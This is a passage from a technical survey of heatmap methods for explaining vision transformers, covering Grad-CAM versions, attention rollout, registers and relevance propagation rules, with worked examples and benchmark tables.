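In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmaps serve only as illustrations. Another 23 papers use them inside a method, for instance to guide patch masking or to produce a rough first segmentation, and 17 use them for quantitative analysis. An unclear procedure is a bigger problem in these 40 papers because it affects results as well as pictures.

The sample leaves out most preprints and most specialist journals, including most medical ones, and the keyword search misses papers that mention Grad-CAM only in a caption or in their code. Its definitions are broad, counting Score-CAM as Grad-CAM, and Swin and CLIP as vision transformers. Sorting the papers took judgement because many descriptions were incomplete. The rule that brought in earlier adaptations probably inflates the share of well-documented papers slightly.

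More importantly, the table describes what authors cited and explained, not whether their heatmaps were good. Authors who cite only the original Grad-CAM paper may still have used a sensible layer, and may even name it. Wall and colleagues did not test the faithfulness of any heatmap. Their numbers support a strong complaint about reproducibility, but they do not show that most published heatmaps are wrong.

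### Two baselines with the same name

The ambiguity also affects comparisons of Grad-CAM with newer methods, because the result depends on which version of Grad-CAM the researchers ran. Chefer and colleagues used the attention weights in the class token's row of the last attention layer, dropped the class token's own entry, and treated the heads as channels. They called this "the best way we found" to apply Grad-CAM but did not derive it. Wall and colleagues criticize the description as incomplete, although the appendix to Chefer and colleagues' paper specifies which row to use and what the heads stand for.

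In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) used token activations instead. They tried different layers of ViT-B/16, and the output of layer 8 worked best. They averaged the gradients over all 197 tokens, including the class token, so their weights mix the two kinds described above. Leaving out the class token lowered the negative perturbation score from 45.26 to 41.29 on a CLIP model.

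They also tested an attention version like the one from Chefer and colleagues, but listed it separately as AttentionCAM. On a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, AttentionCAM's four perturbation scores match the earlier "GradCAM" scores to within a few hundredths, except that the two positive perturbation scores appear in swapped columns. The match makes sense because only the class token's row of the attention map has a gradient in the last block, so averaging over the whole map instead of that row changes the head weights by little more than a constant factor.

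The table shows how much the two versions' scores differ in tests by Bousselham and colleagues. Higher is better for negative perturbation, and lower is better for positive perturbation. The CLIP models come from the public OpenCLIP collection, and ViT-bigG/14 has about 2.5 billion parameters.

| Model and class explained | Negative: tokens | Negative: attention | Positive: tokens | Positive: attention |
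|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ViT-B/16, true class | 42.97 | 42.03 | 26.99 | 34.05 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, true class | 45.26 | 39.68 | 22.86 | 34.12 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, predicted class | 32.01 | 39.56 | 36.52 | 34.28 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, true class | 40.98 | 54.74 | 56.31 | 39.27 |

On the ImageNet model, computing "Grad-CAM" from tokens instead of attention weights improves its positive perturbation score by seven points. On the smaller CLIP model, the token version scores better when the heatmap explains the true class but worse when it explains the predicted class. On the largest model, the attention version scores much better. Part of that gap may come from the choice of layer, since Bousselham and colleagues name the best layer only for ViT-B/16.

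The CLIP ViT-B/16 rows also fit the point about head weights. Switching from the predicted class to the true class changes the token version's scores by more than 13 points in both tests, but the attention version's by less than 0.2. Chefer and colleagues found that their Grad-CAM heatmaps differed between two objects in the same picture, so the attention version can be class-specific, even though the choice of class barely affects its scores on this model.

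A statement such as "our method outperforms Grad-CAM" therefore needs to include the version of Grad-CAM used. "Grad-CAM" scores from different papers belong in one table only if the papers are confirmed to have used the same procedure.

### Choosing a layer by its results

There is a reasonable case for avoiding the last layers, because their tokens mix the most information from different patches. A heatmap from layer 8 may look better than one from layer 12 simply because its high values still fall on the right patches.

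But a heatmap looks good when it covers the object, and a layer can produce such heatmaps for reasons unrelated to the decision. For example, a heatmap from around layers 5 and 6 of ViT-B/16 may outline an object well because object boundaries are clearest in those tokens. Choosing a layer by how good its heatmaps look also assumes that the model relies on the object. If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass, the search will discard the layer that shows this, because its heatmap misses the cow. The heatmap then loses its main use, which is to reveal faults like the one in the doctor and nurse classifier.

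Choosing a layer by benchmark score is better than choosing by eye, but it has a similar weakness if the benchmark measures localization. Bousselham and colleagues searched the layers and reported the best one for Grad-CAM in their localization test on OpenImages, a large collection of everyday photographs. This is generous to Grad-CAM as a baseline, since the search can only help it, but the score is too optimistic an estimate of how it would do on new images because they used the same images to choose the layer and to score it.

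A layer that works for one model may not suit another. Bousselham and colleagues measured how strongly each layer contributed to their own method's heatmaps in three CLIP models with the same architecture and training objective. The last layer contributed most in two of them and the second-to-last in the third. Contributions also varied by class, with the middle layers mattering more for "person" than for most other classes. These measurements concern a different method, but they give little reason to expect one best layer for Grad-CAM.

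Averaging the heatmaps of all layers avoids the need to choose one. When Bousselham and colleagues did this for Grad-CAM on the CLIP ViT-B/16, the localization score rose from 8.72 with a hand-picked layer to 9.51, and the perturbation scores hardly changed. Both localization scores are low, however. If a single layer is necessary, researchers can choose it with a faithfulness test on separate images and then keep it fixed.

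### What a paper needs to state

Wall and colleagues do not recommend a particular version. They ask authors to give enough detail for someone else to produce the same heatmap:

- the layer, and the place within the block
- the target score, and whether it comes before or after the softmax
- which tokens supply the gradients, and what the program averages, adds or discards
- for per-head tables, how and when it combines the heads
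- how it removes extra tokens, rebuilds the grid and enlarges it

They also ask that the interpretation fit the source of the heatmap, so that nobody describes a map of attention weights as if it showed what the patches contain. Citing the original Grad-CAM paper doesn't supply this information, and neither does citing a code library unless the authors add the settings they used. In image-text models, where the heatmap may come from attention between words and patches, authors also need to name the words and say how they combined them.

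The list should also include how the layer was chosen, for the reasons above, and which tokens the classifier uses. A medical example shows why the tokens belong on the list. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (Shahi and Bagale, 2025) compares heatmaps from seven networks, including ViT-B/16. For the transformer, it uses the output of the last block's MLP and averages the gradients over the patch tokens. It fits every network with a custom classification head but does not state which tokens the transformer's head uses.

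If the classification head uses only the class token, as in the standard model, Shahi and Bagale's formula gives a heatmap of zeros. Yet their transformer heatmaps have visible hot spots, and they report a "lung attention ratio", based on a rough outline of the lungs, of 0.605 for bacterial pneumonia and 0.172 for normal X-rays. Either the head uses the patch tokens, or the program computed something other than the formula. The published description fits both possibilities, so a reader cannot tell what the ratios measure. Shahi and Bagale nevertheless treat the heatmaps as evidence that the networks are trustworthy.

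One sentence could have supplied the missing information, such as this one for the library recipe: "In ViT-B/16, which classifies from the class token, we took the normalized input of block 12, averaged the gradients of the predicted class's pre-softmax score over the 196 patch tokens, summed the channels weighted by these averages, set negative values to zero, and enlarged the 14 × 14 grid by bilinear interpolation."

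## Raw attention maps and attention rollout

Every version of Grad-CAM needs gradients and a choice of layer. Attention weights are a simpler starting point, because a vision transformer already computes them and each row of the attention matrix contains one number per patch.

### The class token's attention as a heatmap

A raw attention map for ViT-B/16 averages the class token's row of 197 attention weights over the 12 heads of the last layer. The weight that the class token gives itself is dropped, and the other 196 are arranged in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarged. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) uses this method and adapts it for models without a class token, such as Swin, by averaging the rows of all tokens, so that a patch's score shows how much attention it receives from the others.

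These maps became popular with DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that also learned without labels. Its last-layer attention often follows the outline of an object closely. However, the map leaves out most of what determines the class score. A patch's contribution is its attention weight $a_{0j}$ times $g\cdot v_j$, the support that its value gives the class, and raw attention shows only the weight. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and $g\cdot v_j$ is −1 for the first and 2 for the second. Their contributions are −0.6 and 0.4, so the first patch is three times as hot on the map as the second even though it lowers the class score.

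The last layer's attention map also omits the MLPs and all the earlier layers. Eleven layers have already mixed information between tokens by that point, so a token's attention weight does not show which parts of the original image its content came from.

### Rolling attention back to the image

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to deal with the earlier layers. They developed it for text, but it works the same way on patches. For each layer $\ell$, rollout averages the heads into one attention map $\bar A_\ell$, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the skip connection, and halves the result so that every row still adds up to one. It then multiplies the layers together:

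$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12\,(I+\bar A_\ell), \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1$$

The class token's row of $R$, without its own entry, is the heatmap.

Take a model with two layers, a class token and two patches. In layer 1, the attention rows are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the class token, (0, 0.5, 0.5) for patch 1 and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for patch 2. In layer 2, the class token's row is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Adding the identity and halving gives

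$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0&0.75&0.25\\0&0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{class-token row of }\hat A_2=(0.6,\;0.1,\;0.3)$$

The two patches therefore get

$$\text{patch 1: } 0.6\times0.3+0.1\times0.75+0.3\times0.05=0.27$$

$$\text{patch 2: } 0.6\times0.1+0.1\times0.25+0.3\times0.95=0.37$$

The remaining 0.36 stays with the class token. Each product is one path from the class token back to a patch, and *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that rollout adds up all the paths. Last-layer attention gives the patches 0.2 and 0.6, a much larger difference than in rollout. Rollout narrows the difference because the class token attended heavily to patch 1 in layer 1 and retained part of that information. This path contributes 0.18 to patch 1's score.

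Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a maximum-flow algorithm finds the total that can pass from the class token to each patch. In the example, patch 1 gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45 and patch 2 gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.50. Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

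The original tests used a six-layer text model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema replaced one word at a time and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. But it was also 0.69 for raw attention from the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed. On a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. Rollout clearly improved on last-layer attention in the small model, but these results only weakly support using it on a vision transformer.

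### Why every class gets the same heatmap

Neither raw attention nor rollout is class-specific. For an image $x$, the model computes $\bar A_1(x),\dots,\bar A_L(x)$ from the pixels and the weights of its layers. Raw attention is a row of $\bar A_L(x)$, and rollout is a row of a product of the matrices $\tfrac12(I+\bar A_\ell(x))$. The class $c$ enters only afterwards, through the classifier's weights $w_c$ and bias $b_c$. Neither heatmap formula contains these, so the heatmap is the same for every class.

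In the picture of a cat beside a dog, "tiger cat" and "boxer" get the same heatmap. Replacing the trained classifier's weights with random numbers would make the predictions useless but would not change the heatmap. The proof also applies to CLIP, whose image encoder never receives the caption. It does not apply to models in which words and patches attend to each other, because changing the text changes their attention weights. Weighting the attention maps by their gradients makes the heatmap depend on the class, as a later section explains.

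### Testing rollout's assumptions

Rollout would describe a layer exactly if the layer replaced each token with an equal mixture of that token and the attention-weighted average of all tokens. Real layers also multiply the tokens by value matrices that differ between heads, and they apply normalization and an MLP.

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found a case in which the simplified description predicts something false. Rola measured how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ, using the Dobrushin coefficient:

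$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,j}\sum_k |R_{ik}-R_{jk}|$$

The coefficient is 1 if two tokens draw on entirely different sources and 0 if all tokens draw on the same sources in the same proportions. For the patches of DINOv2-L, a 24-layer model, the rollout averaged over 512 images had a coefficient of 0.0022. Averaging over images lowers the coefficient, but an upper bound on the coefficient for individual images was also small, at 0.065 on average.

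DINOv2-L's final patch tokens support segmentation and depth estimation, which require them to differ, but rollout implies that they are nearly interchangeable. Rola concludes that the discrepancy must come from the parts of the network that rollout leaves out or from the fixed weight of one half that it gives the skip connection. With a coefficient this small, rollout gives nearly the same heatmap whichever patch it starts from.

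*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) proves that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. The paper studies transformers that process tables of medical measurements. It uses rollout to describe how attention spreads information, and explicitly does not treat it as a faithful attribution of the prediction.

Measurements also contradict the assumption of equal weights. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) splits the output of each attention step, including the skip connection and normalization, into a part from the token itself and a part from other tokens, then compares the lengths of the two vectors. Other tokens accounted for 19% on average in the language model BERT and 16% in RoBERTa, while rollout's formula implies 49% and 48%. The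 error compounds with depth. Over twelve layers, a token that keeps 51% of itself at each layer retains about 0.03% along the direct path, while one that keeps 81% retains about 8%.

No single corrected weight for the skip connection would suit a vision transformer. In the later layers, as described earlier, the skip connection dominates for patch tokens but not for the class token, and Raghu and colleagues found the reverse in the first few layers. In the worked example, if the class token's skip connection has a weight of 0.9 in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2, and the patches keep the usual one half, the heatmap values become 0.18 and 0.56. These are close to the last-layer attention values, so the difference between the two methods came largely from assuming a weight of one half for the class token. Adjusting the weights would not fully fix rollout, because Raghu and colleagues found that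 the late changes to the class token come mostly from the MLPs, which rollout ignores.

### Hot spots on empty background

Even as a record of attention, these maps can be hard to read. In many models, a few patches of sky or wall receive far more of the class token's attention than the object does. If one such patch has a weight of 0.3 and the object's patches have 0.01 each, the object is almost invisible on a colour scale that runs up to 0.3.

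The main explanation is the outlier tokens described earlier, which have very large norms and hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues found that they form on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, where the model loses little by discarding local detail. In the largest DINOv2 model, they emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of the training. The heat correctly shows that the class token uses information from these tokens, but that information need not describe the sky. Rollout does not fix this, because it assumes that every token keeps half of its content in each layer. It therefore leaves heat on a patch whose local content is largely gone.

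Adding a single register during training removed the visible artefacts from the attention maps of DINOv2-L. Registers also helped LOST, a method that uses a model's patch features to find objects without labels. On a standard set of photographs, its success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with the supervised model DeiT-III, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

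Baxevanakis and colleagues found that a token can be a strong hot spot in DINOv2-L's attention map without having an unusually large norm. They also found outlier tokens in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, so using a small model does not reliably avoid them.

### Clean maps that miss the main source

Registers make an attention map cleaner, but the cleaner map does not explain the output any better. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this on four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer, they let the class token attend only to patches or only to registers, and compared each result with the normal output.

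In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the normal relationships between images almost perfectly. In the two larger ones, this agreement no longer held, and in the largest, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches did. For one image, the largest model's attention map looked clean, but the cosine similarity between what the class token took from the patches and its total input from that attention step was −0.0092, so the two were essentially unrelated. Lappe and Giese chose this image as a striking case, and others showed less separation. They also report that the class token's own skip connection causes a similar problem in large models without registers.

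Registers do not appear in an attention map, so anyone who publishes one could also report what share of the class token's attention went to patches. Rollout has a theoretical advantage because it can trace a register back to the patches it drew on in earlier layers, but only under the assumptions that fail, as discussed above.

### Moving the artefacts without retraining

Registers originally required training a model from scratch, but Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* how to add them to a trained model. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they traced the outliers to the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations on the outlier patches. They added one extra token, initially all zeros, copied each of these neurons' highest activation into it, and set the neurons to zero on all other tokens. This moved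 the outliers from the image patches to the extra token.

Moving the activations left accuracy on ImageNet without further training at 71.3%. In DINOv2-L, it made the attention maps look as clean as those of the version trained with registers, and it raised a segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. Deleting the activations instead cut the OpenCLIP model's accuracy by about 20%. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a related effect. After the most extreme tokens are masked, other tokens develop extreme values and attract the attention instead, evidently because the model has to store this information somewhere.

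The extra token improves the attention map without making the model rely more on the object. Attention that used to fall on a patch of sky now goes to a token outside the image, so Lappe and Giese's caution probably applies here too.

Other remedies change the attention step. *DINOv3* (2025) compares one of them, a learned attention bias, with registers in a 7-billion-parameter model. Registers eliminated the outliers, but the bias left some.

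### Whether attention explains a prediction

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) summarizes the dispute over attention as an explanation, which began with text models. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights are not faithful, because shuffling them often leaves the prediction unchanged. For the other side, the paper cites Wiegreffe and Pinter for the view that an explanation should also be plausible to people, and Bibal and colleagues for the view that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

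Kobayashi and colleagues suggest why transformers often tolerate losing their learned attention patterns. If four fifths of a token's new content comes from the token itself, rearranging the rest may not change much. This slightly weakens the shuffling argument, since the attention weights could still describe the mixing between tokens correctly. But it also means the weights describe only a small part of the computation.

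*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout for vision transformers on the grounds that it uses the matrices that carried information into the class token during the prediction, and so stays closer to the model's computation than a gradient calculated afterwards. By contrast, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative visualizations rather than faithful measurements.

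Attention weights are part of the computation, as the defence holds, but calling the resulting score a property of the decision goes too far. A map can correctly show that the class token drew on both the cat and the dog, and such maps can help reveal when it did not draw on one of them. They cannot show why "tiger cat" scored higher than "boxer". The hot spots in the background support the same conclusion. In *DEX-AR* (2026), a study of models that generate text about images, the tokens at such hot spots had high attention but a negligible gradient for the predicted word. That comparison rests on example images, so it shows that a token can have high attention and little influence, but not how often this happens.

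### Filtering attention statistically

Ayyar and colleagues try to reduce the noise in attention maps with RFEM, which computes a separate rollout for each head instead of averaging the heads first. In each rollout map, RFEM sets values at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean to one and all others to zero. It then sums the filtered maps, weighting each by its highest value before filtering. This is meant to preserve a few strong signals that averaging would dilute.

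RFEM was compared with plain rollout on photographs of Mexican buildings and on SALICON, a set of everyday scenes. Both sets include records of where people looked, though SALICON's come from mouse movements.

| Test | Buildings: rollout | Buildings: RFEM | SALICON: rollout | SALICON: RFEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.323 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
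| Correlation with human gaze | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.603 |

The faithfulness gains are small on the buildings and almost absent on SALICON. Agreement with human gaze improves on both, but this is evidence only of plausibility, because a model need not use what people look at. RFEM also beat rollout in a perturbation test on 5,000 ImageNet images, and it takes 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 0.011 for rollout. Its maps do not depend on the class unless gradients are added. Ayyar and colleagues add them in a second version, which scores better on most of their tests.

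Keeping the heads separate means that RFEM's heatmap can depend on how the heads are numbered, which is arbitrary. RFEM multiplies head 1 of one layer by head 1 of the next, and so on, even though every head in a layer updates the same tokens and every head in the next layer takes those tokens as input. Renumbering the heads in one layer, along with their weights, would not change the model's predictions but could change the RFEM heatmap. Plain rollout avoids this problem because it averages the heads before multiplying.

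## Relevance propagation through attention layers

Rollout follows only the attention weights and gives every class the same heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target score and passes it backward through every operation in the network, including the value matrices and MLPs. At each operation, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total the same. The shares that reach the pixels or patches form the heatmap.

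### The basic rule

A linear layer computes $z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j$. If output $j$ has relevance $R_j$, input $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose a score of 4 comes from two inputs, $x_1=2$ with weight 3 and $x_2=1$ with weight −2. Relevance propagation starts from the score and assigns each input its contribution, 6 and −2, which add up to 4. In a linear network like this one, an input's relevance equals the amount the score drops when that input is set to zero, which is 6 for $x_1$.

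When contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares become very large. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The γ-rule gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the output. With γ = 0.25, the two inputs in the example get 5.45 and −1.45, and with a very large γ they get 4 and 0. The total is always 4, but the negative share, which represents evidence against the class, shrinks toward zero as γ grows.

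### Why attention breaks the rule

The basic rule assumes that the weights are fixed and only the inputs need relevance. In the attention product $O=AV$, both $A$ and $V$ depend on the image. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the result, 2, has a relevance of 2. The rule gives all of that relevance to whichever factor is not treated as fixed, so applying it to both gives a total of 4. Chefer and colleagues showed that matrix products do not conserve relevance in general, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proved in *AttnLRP* that the basic rule doubles it.

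Splitting relevance at a skip connection in proportion to each branch's value conserves the total but can still ruin the heatmap. If a token holds 1,000 in some channel and the attention step adds −999, the sum is 1. A relevance of 1 is then split into 1,000 for the skip branch and −999 for the attention branch. These shares add up correctly, but a small percentage error in either one can outweigh the score.

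Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. Multiplying all its inputs by the same factor hardly changes its output, so a linear approximation assigns almost no relevance to the inputs and nearly all of it to a constant term. The relevance is lost before it reaches the patches. Softmax also has a constant term, because it turns $N$ zeros into $N$ weights of $1/N$.

Early work avoided some of these problems by not propagating relevance all the way to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of text models, used relevance only to compare attention heads, so it propagated no further than the heads. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the MLPs.

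### Combining relevance with gradients

Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance wherever the network adds or multiplies two computed tables $u$ and $v$. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the total relevance that the basic rule gives each table, and $S$ the total that arrived from the layer above. The new relevance of $u$ is

$$\bar R^{u}=R^{u}\cdot\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u}$$

and the formula for $v$ is the same with the roles exchanged. In the skip-connection example, the shares of 1,000 and −999 become 0.5003 and 0.4997. They add up to 1 and neither is huge. However, the second branch now has a positive share although it lowered the value. The formula preserves the relative size of the two totals but loses their signs.

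The heatmap does not come directly from the relevance that reaches the image. For each block $b$, the method takes the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention weights and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights. It sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, and adds the identity matrix for the skip connection:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

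For example, if an entry's product is 0.3 in one head and −0.1 in another, the negative value is set to zero and the average is 0.15. The matrices from each block are then multiplied as in rollout to give $C$. Chefer and colleagues number the blocks from the output, so $\bar A^{(1)}$ belongs to the twelfth block of ViT-B/16. The patch scores are the class token's row of $C$, excluding the class token's own entry.

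"Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" (2020) reported ImageNet results on ViT-base that were clearly better than those of existing methods. The perturbation scores below are for the predicted class.

| Method | mIoU | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| LRP stopped at the last attention map | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
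| Rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.1 |
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 40.82 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP to the input | 32.89 | 41.94 | 43.49 |

LRP propagated to the input did worst in two of the three tests. It was also barely class-specific, since explaining the true class instead of the predicted one changed its positive perturbation score only from 41.94 to 41.93. The same switch improved the combined method's score from 17.03 to 16.04. The large lead over Grad-CAM applies only to the attention-weight version.

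Much of the gain comes from the last block. Using only that block's product of gradient and relevance gave an mIoU of 59.93 and a positive perturbation score of 18.01. Raw attention and Grad-CAM in the table use the same block, so multiplying across layers contributes little to the advantage over them. Using only a block near the input gave an mIoU of 39.06. When Chefer and colleagues kept all blocks but replaced the gradients with plain attention weights, the mIoU was 59.88.

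The method uses conserved relevance in its intermediate steps, but its final scores no longer add up to the class score. Achtibat and colleagues object that multiplying relevance by the gradient gives something close to the average squared relevance. Squaring removes the sign, so to the extent that this approximation holds, a patch that counted against the class can still appear hot in the heatmap. Chefer and colleagues later dropped the relevance step and kept the gradients (see the next section).

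### AttnLRP: a rule for each step of attention

In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues propagate relevance back to the pixels by choosing a rule for each operation, instead of multiplying attention maps.

| Operation | Rule | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | share by contribution, with the γ-rule outside attention in vision transformers | biases absorb a part |
| Activation function | pass relevance on unchanged | conserved |
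| Matrix product | share by contribution, then halve | conserved |
| Softmax | linear approximation at the actual input | a constant term absorbs a part |
| Normalization | treat the scaling factor as fixed | conserved |

For the product $O=AV$, with $j$ the receiving token, $i$ the source token and $p$ the channel, the attention weights and values receive

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{jp},\qquad R(V_{ip})=\sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{jp}$$

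In the earlier example, the attention weight of 0.5 and the value of 4 now each get a relevance of 1. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. If either factor were zero, the product would be zero, so both should get equal credit.

For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

$$R(x_i)=x_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

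A softmax turns inputs of 1 and 0 into outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, AttnLRP assigns 0.27 to the first input, nothing to the second, and the remaining 0.73 to a constant term. Earlier variants distributed this remainder among the inputs to conserve the total relevance. An input of zero could then receive relevance, which the next backward step divided by almost zero. On a language model, this produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, whereas AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

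Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on 3,200 ImageNet images. They ran positive and negative perturbation, tracking the class score instead of accuracy, and measured the area between the two curves, where larger is better. Random heatmaps scored 0.01. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. KernelSHAP estimates each region's contribution by running the model on many partly hidden copies of the image.

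| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |

On ViT-B/16, most of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, which reduces the noise that builds up over many layers. Adding the γ-rule to CP-LRP raises the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's own attention rules add only 0.13 more. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. Their attention rules make a bigger difference in some language models and give relevance scores for queries and keys, which CP-LRP cannot do.

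The γ-rule has to be tuned. Achtibat and colleagues used a perturbation test to choose γ = 0.25 for the patch-embedding layer and 0.05 for the other linear layers outside attention. They also tuned several competing methods, but warn that other models may need different values. They left out Chefer and colleagues' original method because its relevance scores were unstable in preliminary experiments, so the table includes only the later version, gradient-weighted rollout, alongside the other competitors.

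### Relevance for a patch's position

A patch token enters the first block as the sum of a patch embedding $E_i$ and a position embedding $P_i$. When the relevance arrives at this sum, some of it belongs to the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods ignored this part and so failed to conserve the total. For each channel of the token $z_i=E_i+P_i$, they apply the usual rule for addition:

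$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{E_i+P_i}\,R(z_i)$$

If the patch contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 for the patch and 1 for the position. The final patch score is the sum of the positive relevance from both sources. Because this sum leaves out negative relevance, the heatmap does not conserve the total either.

Bakish and colleagues tested the change on three sizes of DeiT and used AttnLRP's rules for everything else. The perturbation scores are again for the predicted class.

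| Model | Negative: AttnLRP | Negative: with position | Positive: AttnLRP | Positive: with position | mIoU: AttnLRP | mIoU: with position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 43.83 | 50.13 | 2.80 | 3.58 | 52.85 | 55.92 |
| Small | 50.66 | 53.48 | 10.51 | 9.14 | 50.00 | 51.70 |
| Base | 52.19 | 54.97 | 10.78 | 9.92 | 50.10 | 51.40 |

Negative perturbation and mIoU improve for every model, but positive perturbation gets worse on the tiny model, and on the base model when the heatmap explains the true class. Position therefore seems to help identify unimportant patches more than it helps rank the most important ones.

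In example images, position relevance alone covered whole animals more evenly than AttnLRP did. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position relevance captures spatial structure. Including it also makes the heatmap harder to interpret, because a position embedding is the same for every image. A patch may be highlighted partly because of its location, and the combined heatmap does not separate this from the effect of its content.

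### Where relevance and removal disagree

Leave-one-out removes one input at a time and records the change in the score. In a linear network, this change equals the input's relevance, but attention is not linear. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the two differ.

Their simplest example is the product $2\times3\times4=24$. If the program computes $(2\times3)\times4$, the equal-split rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes $2\times(3\times4)$, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The result is the same, but the explanation depends on where the brackets are. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

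You et al. found the same dependence in a small network for handwritten digits. Its attention had no softmax, so they could change the order of the matrix products without changing the predictions. The AttnLRP scores from the two orders correlated at 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two products and prevents this reordering, so the experiment shows a weakness in the rule but not how much it affects a real ViT.

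The softmax rule may be a second source of error. You et al. tested the language model BERT on sentences from film reviews and found an average correlation with leave-one-out of 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which skips the softmax. Skipping it in the middle and later layers gave the largest gains. On full-length reviews, however, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

Agreement with leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, though. In a perturbation test on the same sentences, AttnLRP scored 0.83, CP-LRP 0.79 and leave-one-out 0.78. On the full reviews, the scores were 6.36, 6.75 and 3.14. Removing one word may change little if another word carries the same information, and the same is likely true of neighbouring image patches. You et al. did not test a vision transformer, but their results give a reason to try CP-LRP with the γ-rule alongside AttnLRP on images, especially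 since the two methods' faithfulness scores on images are so close.

### Weighting the skip connection by gradients

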